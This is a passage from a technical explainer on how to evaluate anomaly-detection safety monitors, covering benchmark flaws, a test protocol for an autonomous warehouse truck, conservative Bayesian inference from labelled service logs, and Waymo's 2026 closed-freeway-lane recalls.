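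*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors could still get good scores, comparing them with the best of six real detectors on 250 recordings. A single random attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's score on 11% of recordings for affiliation F1, about 5% for the ROC scores and 2% for VUS-PR. With the best of 41 random attempts, these figures rose to 98%, about 60% and 8%.

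The difference arises because anomalies are rare. When a long recording contains one short anomaly, a random detector's ROC score varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many attempts can be high. Its precision-recall score stays near the share of abnormal steps, which was typically 0.34%. Lyu chose the best attempt separately for each recording, and finding one random seed that does well on all 250 is much harder. Published averages are therefore probably less inflated than these figures suggest, but a buyer should still ask how many runs the developer tried and prefer results that include all of them.

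### Trivial anomalies, wrong labels and simple baselines

Test data can be as misleading as the score. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) describes four faults in popular datasets: anomalies that are trivial to detect, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and a tendency for anomalies to come at the end of a recording.

In a widely used Yahoo collection, 316 of the 367 recordings can be solved with a single line of code, which typically compares each jump in the data with a threshold. This shows that most of the anomalies are large jumps that any reasonable method could find. It doesn't show that one fixed rule would work in practice, because the settings were tuned for each recording using the correct answers.

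Wu and Keogh make the same criticism of the NASA data collected by Hundman and colleagues, and estimate that perhaps 10% of the examples are mildly challenging. Hundman and colleagues had expected fixed limits to miss many of the anomalies. Both can be right, because a signal that freezes at a normal value stays within its limits, but a rule that looks for three equal readings in a row will catch it.

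Wrong labels lower a detector's score even when its detections are correct. In one Yahoo recording, two drops in the signal are almost identical, but only one is labelled as an anomaly. The position of anomalies can also inflate a detector's score. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) notes that when anomalies come at the end of a recording, a detector can improve its score by guessing that the last steps are abnormal.

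With such data, it is hard to tell whether a complicated model has learned anything useful. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that simple methods, such as PCA and the distance to the nearest normal example, did as well as leading deep detectors or better. Linear models trained to imitate the deep ones also performed about as well as the originals, so the extra complexity brought little benefit on those datasets. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) uses an even simpler baseline, the absolute value of the signal, which also scored highly.

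### What the newer benchmarks correct

Liu and Paparrizos built the TSB-AD benchmark to address these faults. It contains 1,070 recordings from 40 datasets, which four people checked with help from detection algorithms. Liu and Paparrizos tuned 40 detectors on a separate set of recordings and ranked them by VUS-PR. On single signals, a version of PCA came first and more than half of the top 12 were statistical methods. Neural networks did better on recordings with many signals, where a simple convolutional network ranked near the top, but so did PCA.

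To add more single-signal recordings, Liu and Paparrizos split recordings with many signals into single signals and kept the ones on which existing detectors scored best. This removes useless signals and bad labels, but it also biases the selection towards anomalies that existing methods can find.

Deep models may be catching up, since the 2026 detector by Moya-Mota and colleagues clearly beat PCA on curated recordings. However, good results on such data may not carry over to a live monitor. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) follows the TSB-AD procedure but scales each recording by its overall mean and spread, which are unavailable until the recording ends. The paper states that online detection is not its focus.

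The European Space Agency's benchmark is closer to real operation. Anomalies and other unusual events make up less than 2% of its data. Kotowski and colleagues trained detectors on the first half of each mission and tested them on the second, so no detector could learn from later data. They left out a third mission because its anomalies were few and trivial.

Kotowski and colleagues also changed the precision calculation. If a score counts each continuous alarm as one detection, a detector whose alarm never stops has perfect precision, because its single alarm overlaps every anomaly. They therefore multiply precision by the share of normal time without an alarm, which gives a permanent alarm a score of zero. If eight of ten alarms are real but the alarm is on for 5% of normal time, the corrected precision is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

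A separate score penalises repeated alarms for the same anomaly, which operators find almost as annoying as false alarms. On six channels of the first mission, the adapted NASA system scored about 0.87 on this measure because it merges neighbouring alarms, while the other detectors scored 0.07 or less. The truck's owner could easily merge alarms too, by treating all warnings within a few seconds of each other as one.

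No detector performs best on every dataset. A simple isolation forest scored an F0.5 of 0.949 on a small set of channels from the second mission, mainly because most of the events were sudden, obvious changes, but it scored 0.042 on the full set. In *TSB-AutoAD*, Liu, Lee and Paparrizos (2025) likewise warn that a model that does well on one dataset may fail on another.

### A test protocol for the truck

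Before the test, the owner should write down the threshold, the persistence rule and what counts as catching a danger, which here is an alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the violation. If the owner adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, the owner needs to repeat the test on new data.

All records from one trip must go into the same set, just as all images of one snack should have been kept together in the insulin study. The test set should also include a whole warehouse and at least one truck that contributed no training data. *TimeSeriesBench* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that most detectors are trained on the earlier part of a recording and tested only on its later part, which does not show how they perform on a new source. For the same reason, the test trips should take place after the training trips.

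Real failures are too rare to test the monitor on every fault, so the owner has to inject some. For the truck, these could include a dragging brake, a distance sensor that drifts by 2 centimetres per record, missing records, glare, and an overhanging load. Each fault should vary in size and starting time, so that the monitor cannot pass by detecting only one version. If the monitor detects a fault in all of 60 independent trials, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of such faults. This applies only to faults like the injected ones, and real faults may be harder to detect.

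Changing a recorded sensor reading is enough to test an anomaly detector, but it cannot show how the truck would have reacted to the false reading. Testing faults that affect the driving requires a simulator or a closed test area.

The owner should deliberately leave some conditions out of the training data. For example, the owner could train the monitor without any trips on ramps, test it on ramps, and report that result separately. A monitor that fails on ramps may still be usable if it detects the condition and signals the truck to slow down.

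The owner should report lead time as the share of dangers with at least 1.5 seconds of warning, because an average can hide late alarms. If half the alarms come 1 second before the danger and half come 3 seconds before, the average is 2 seconds, but half the alarms are too late.

The report should give false alarms per operating hour, since a rate per record means little to the people who work beside the truck. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten hours, the owner needs about 30 hours of safe driving without a false alarm. To show that it is below one in 100 hours with the same confidence, the owner needs about 300 hours, or 20 days at the truck's 15 hours a day. The owner should also test three simpler alarms on the same data: a fixed distance limit, PCA, and an alarm that fires at random as often as the learned monitor does. If the learned monitor does not clearly beat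 all three, the owner should use the simplest one that works.

During these tests the monitor can run without control of the brakes. The last stage connects the fallback, first at low speed with foam pallets and dummies, then at full speed with heavy loads and on wet floors. The owner should measure the final gap, whether the load shifts, whether a vehicle behind can stop, and how often control switches back and forth. Someone should also unplug the monitor mid-trip to confirm that the truck stops when it loses the signal. The owner should compare violations and completed trips with the fallback connected and disconnected, because a monitor could prevent every violation by keeping the truck at a standstill.

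## Judging the monitor from its record in service

Once the owner connects the fallback, the truck brakes after every alarm, so the log no longer directly shows whether the alarm was right. To measure the monitor's errors in service, someone has to review its decisions, including those not to raise an alarm, and work out what each one should have been.

### Labelling each decision

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how to judge a driverless car's monitor from its record in service. The car's main software proposes a movement, and the monitor either allows it or intervenes. Each choice counts as one decision, however many camera images and laser readings went into it. The truck's monitor makes ten decisions a second, or 540,000 on a day of 300 trips.

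The car logs each decision with the software version, the inputs the monitor received and the driving conditions. Complete logging isn't always practical, but it has a precedent in a large US trial of connected vehicles. Recorders in that trial stored data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later used the recordings to distinguish valid, false and missed warnings.

Someone then labels each decision under a rule fixed beforehand. The rule is that the monitor should have intervened if continuing with the proposed movement would have broken the safety requirement, and should have allowed it otherwise. The rule must not use the monitor's own danger score, because the labels would then depend on the score they are used to evaluate.

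When the monitor raised no alarm and nobody else intervened, the later record usually shows whether the silence was correct. On the truck, a program can check the five seconds after each silence for violations of the half-metre rule. As in the tests before service, an alarm less than 1.5 seconds before a violation counts as a miss. The labels can be wrong when the record misses an event. For example, if an overhanging load scrapes something and no sensor detects it, the silence would be labelled correct.

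If a worker presses the stop button when the monitor has not raised an alarm, evaluators need to treat that case the same way as an alarm, because the worker changed what happened next.

### Reconstructing what an alarm prevented

Suppose the truck is driving at 2 m/s towards a worker who stands 4 metres ahead with his back turned. The monitor raises an alarm, the truck starts to brake, and one second after the alarm the worker steps aside. Had the truck not braked and the worker not moved, the truck would have reached the half-metre limit 1.75 seconds after the alarm. The alarm was false if the worker was about to move anyway, because he would have cleared the aisle with the truck still 2 metres away. But if he moved only because he heard the brakes, the alarm may have saved him. The log is identical in both cases, so any simulation of what would have happened without the alarm must rest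 on an assumption about why the worker moved.

The steering network might also have braked by itself a moment later, and the owner has to decide in advance whether to count that in the network's favor under the rule. Rerunning the network on the logged images works only until the simulated truck leaves the recorded path, after which the simulator has to generate new images.

Salako and Muhammad cite two earlier ways to compare what happens with and without an intervention. Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated runs and replayed them with the safety monitor switched on. For driving on public roads, Schwall and colleagues constructed the path the car would have taken without the intervention and modelled how other road users might have responded. Salako and Muhammad caution that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive. In their own statistics, they assume the labels are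 correct.

The owner can at least show how much the result depends on the simulator. Suppose that of 40 alarms, 10 were necessary under every reasonable assumption, 22 were unnecessary under every one, and the other 8 depend on which assumptions are used. The share of alarms that were right is then between 25% and 45%. Running a new monitor without control of the brakes avoids the problem, because its alarms don't affect what the truck does, but the truck needs some other protection in the meantime.

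Salako and Muhammad illustrate the finished log with six invented decisions. "Observed" means the label comes from the later record, and "reconstructed" means it comes from a simulation.

| Decision | Speed | Distance to object | Closing speed | Monitor | Right decision | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 m/s | 24.6 m | 7.4 m/s | allow | allow | observed | correct |
| 418 | 15.1 m/s | 23.9 m | 7.6 m/s | intervene | intervene | reconstructed | correct |
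| 419 | 14.9 m/s | 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | intervene | intervene | reconstructed | correct |
| 420 | 14.8 m/s | 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | intervene | allow | reconstructed | false alarm |
| 421 | 14.6 m/s | 21.6 m | 7.1 m/s | allow | allow | observed | correct |
| 422 | 14.5 m/s | 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | allow | intervene | observed | missed alarm |

At decisions 419 and 420, the car was about 3.1 seconds from the object, but only one of the interventions was necessary. Those three numbers cannot account for the difference, so the label must depend on the other inputs and the simulation.

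The distance shrinks by about 0.7 metres from row to row, which at these closing speeds is consistent with ten decisions a second. The monitor therefore intervened a tenth of a second after allowing the movement at decision 417, and this intervention may have changed what happened next. Under Salako and Muhammad's rule, the label for 417 should then also be a reconstruction, unless the safety requirement covers only the next tenth of a second.

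The last step is to keep only the decisions from one set of conditions, such as city driving on a dry day at 10 to 15 m/s with one software version. This excludes decision 418 because the car was going slightly faster than 15 m/s. In the example, 50,000 decisions remain, with two false alarms, two missed alarms and 49,996 correct decisions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Those counts have to support a claim about future errors. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which is a degree of belief in each possible error rate, and updates it with the evidence. But nobody can justify a complete prior for two unknown rates, one for false alarms and one for missed alarms. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements that they can defend, then reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

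Salako and Muhammad's assessor makes two such statements. The first is how confident the assessor is, before the monitor enters service, that it meets its target error rate, based on tests, the quality of the development work and experience with similar systems. The second is a tiny lower limit on the error rate, since no monitor is perfect. The assessor may set this limit for all errors combined or, with more detailed evidence, for false alarms and missed alarms separately. The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent and that the error rates stay constant.

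In the cases below, the lowest confidence is

confidence = a × G / (a × G + (1 − a) × B)

where a is the confidence before service. G is the probability of the observed record under the good monitor that explains it worst, and B is its probability under the bad monitor that explains it best. A good monitor meets the target, and a bad one exceeds the error rate that the assessor wants to rule out.

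Suppose the truck's owner is 90% confident that the monitor is wrong on at most one decision in 100,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most two in 100,000. After 75,000 decisions without an error, G is about 0.47 and B about 0.22, and the formula gives 95%. Whether the log distinguishes false alarms from missed alarms makes no difference here, because it contains no errors.

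### One failure of unknown type

The difference appears after the monitor's first error. Salako and Muhammad's main example has a far stricter target, about one error in 9 billion decisions, and the assessor again starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets it. Where the assessor sets separate limits for each type of error, the lowest rate allowed for each is one in 10¹⁵ decisions. The monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without an error, which gives 95% confidence that its error rate is less than 1% above the target. It then makes one error, and the table shows how many more error-free decisions it needs to get back to 95%.

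| Does the log give the type of error? | Lower limit on errors | Further error-free decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| No | all errors combined | about 10¹⁰ |
| No | each type separately | about 10¹⁰ |
| Yes | each type separately | about 10¹³ |
| Yes | all errors combined | no number is enough |

Learning what kind of error a monitor made can lower the assessor's confidence, which may seem strange. If the log shows only "one error", that error is almost as likely from a monitor that just meets the target as from one that just misses it, and the formula lowers confidence only from 95% to 94.96%. If the log instead shows that the error was a missed alarm, a sceptic can suppose that a monitor that meets the target makes nearly all its errors as false alarms and misses an alarm only once in 10¹⁵ decisions, while the errors of one that fails the target are nearly all missed alarms. The observed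 error is then about 110,000 times as likely from the monitor that fails the target, and confidence falls to about 0.02%.

If there is only a combined limit, the sceptic can go further and suppose that a good monitor never misses an alarm. One missed alarm then rules out the possibility that the monitor is good, and no number of later successes can change that.

Salako and Muhammad argue that an assessor who claims to be conservative has to allow for this possibility, even without believing it, because the stated evidence doesn't exclude it. The coarse analysis also takes a worst case, but it is less cautious than it looks because its description of the errors leaves this possibility out.

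Better evidence about each type of error helps to a limited extent. If earlier tests justified raising the lower limits from one in 10¹⁵ to one in 10¹¹, the formula would still require about a fifth as many further decisions as before. If the log doesn't record the type of each error, an assessor can stay conservative by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. Two errors would require three calculations, one each for two false alarms, two missed alarms, and one of each type.

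The numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive the targets from the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard or from accident rates per vehicle. The truck would need about 4,600 years to make 9 × 10¹¹ decisions. A fleet of 4,500 cars, each making ten decisions a second around the clock, would need under eight months. The fleet would then need seven years to make the further 10¹³, and few fleets would run one version of their software for that long.

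The error rate in Salako and Muhammad's method also counts false alarms and missed alarms together, so the monitor in the earlier calculation, with 108 false alarms a day, would fail any such test within minutes even if it never missed a danger. An owner would do better to make a separate claim about missed alarms. Salako and Muhammad note that the method could be extended to measures of this kind, but it doesn't yet cover whether an intervention comes in time.

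### When one decision resembles the next

The 75,000 decisions in the truck example come from only about 42 trips, and decisions within a trip are far from independent.

Salako and Muhammad model a monitor whose chance of error depends on whether its previous decision was correct, a false alarm or a missed alarm. The assessor states how confident they are that decisions are in fact independent. In their example, the target is one error in 10,000 decisions and the claim is at most one in 100. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence in the claim rises at first as error-free decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero.

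A long clean record can count against a monitor because errors can cluster. Suppose one monitor is wrong on 2% of all decisions, but only during rare, long spells of glare. It could easily make 100,000 correct decisions in a row between spells. A second monitor, with scattered errors at a rate of one in 10,000, would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing so. The longer the clean record, the more likely it is to have come from the first monitor rather than the second, even though the first is wrong far more often overall.

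The simple calculation remains a fair approximation for longer if the assessor is more confident beforehand in independence and in the monitor. For the truck, it would be safer to treat each trip as one decision and to make sure the trips cover many days and conditions. If the owner is already 90% confident that the monitor errs on at most one trip in 1,000, and wants 95% confidence that it errs on at most two in 1,000, the formula requires about 750 error-free trips instead of 42.

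### What evidence survives an update

Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. After an update, the old error counts apply only to the previous version of the monitor, but some of the data behind them is still useful.

If the owner replaces only the monitor, the logged inputs and the correct decision for each remain valid, because they concern what the steering network proposed and what would have followed. The owner can run the new monitor on the same 50,000 inputs and count its errors. But engineers will have studied the four known errors while preparing the update, so success on those four is weak evidence. The test also omits situations that arise only because the new monitor intervenes at different times.

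If the owner replaces the steering network, its proposals change and most of the labels no longer apply. Records of the surroundings, such as how often people step into an aisle, remain useful, as do braking tests if the brakes and loads are the same. The owner can use both to build simulations for the new version, but still has to recalibrate the monitor's error bound.

Statistical methods can carry over some of the confidence gained before a change. According to Salako and Muhammad, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use safe operation before a change as evidence about safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption needs support from outside the old record, and it can be wrong, as it was for the release behind Waymo's school-bus recall, which made the cars worse. Bishop and colleagues suggest starting on a small scale and using safe operation at each stage to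 justify the next, slightly larger one.

New evidence accumulates slowly when errors are rare. Suppose the old monitor missed a danger on one trip in 10,000, and the updated monitor runs for ten days, or 3,000 trips, without a miss. The old monitor would have had a 74% chance of doing the same. The owner would need about 100 days without a miss to be 95% confident that the new monitor is better.

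### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo issued two recalls in 2026 because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the first recall. On 11 April a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

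The version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June described the promised software improvements in general terms, but by 2 July Waymo could list them. The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

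Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the second recall's documents, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

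California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite corrective actions, and an incident in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

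On 19 November Waymo filed the second closed-lane recall, for 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo filed a separate recall the same day concerning police officers' hand signals at intersections, and had completed the update for that recall on 6 November.

The autumn incidents show that Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the June remedy, but the published facts don't establish whether the remedy made entries rarer. Comparing the 13 listed entries in April and May with the 11 in October and November would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each period. Some of the 11 may also have involved cars outside the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system. The November recall covers the fifth and sixth,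 and the published accounts don't divide the 11 entries by generation.

The entries also came in groups, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. If the cars in a group met the same closure, they repeated one failure, and the 13 entries in spring could represent as few as three independent failures. Fleets are especially prone to such repetition because every car runs similar software.

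*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three cars in the state's example entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, but the recall documents date a group of three entries to 9 November. If these are separate events, the state's example came before the update of 6 November and cannot be used to judge it. If they are the same event and one account has the wrong date, the correct date determines whether it happened before or after the update. The update's stated aim was also to reduce exposure, so it could have kept many cars away from closures and still left three to drive into one.

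Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall, but 11 entries without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of nearly one in four entries. The DMV did not wait for a better estimate, which was reasonable because people were working in those lanes.

These documents contain almost no information about how well the cars monitored themselves. When a car slows because it detects a possible construction zone, the detection is an alarm and the slowing is a fallback, so the log-and-label procedure would apply. The report omits how often the cars slowed, how often they were right to, and whether the cars that entered closed lanes detected their mistake. Its field for "any warning that can occur" is blank. It gives no account of how Waymo learned that cars had entered closed lanes, so outsiders can't judge whether the company's monitoring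 found every case.

Waymo attributes the May entries to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These failures need different remedies, and a monitor that relies on the same recognition could catch only the first, in which the car detected the cones but drove between them to avoid something else. Like a log that counts errors without their type, Waymo's description gives no count for each cause, so an outsider can't tell which part of the June remedy failed.

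While its cars are off the freeways, Waymo gets no new evidence about closed lanes from ordinary service. It can replay the recorded approaches to closed lanes, run closed-course trials, or have people drive the cars past real closures while the software logs its proposals without carrying them out. To show with 95% confidence that the cars would enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with the same software version, without the software ever proposing to enter a closed lane.
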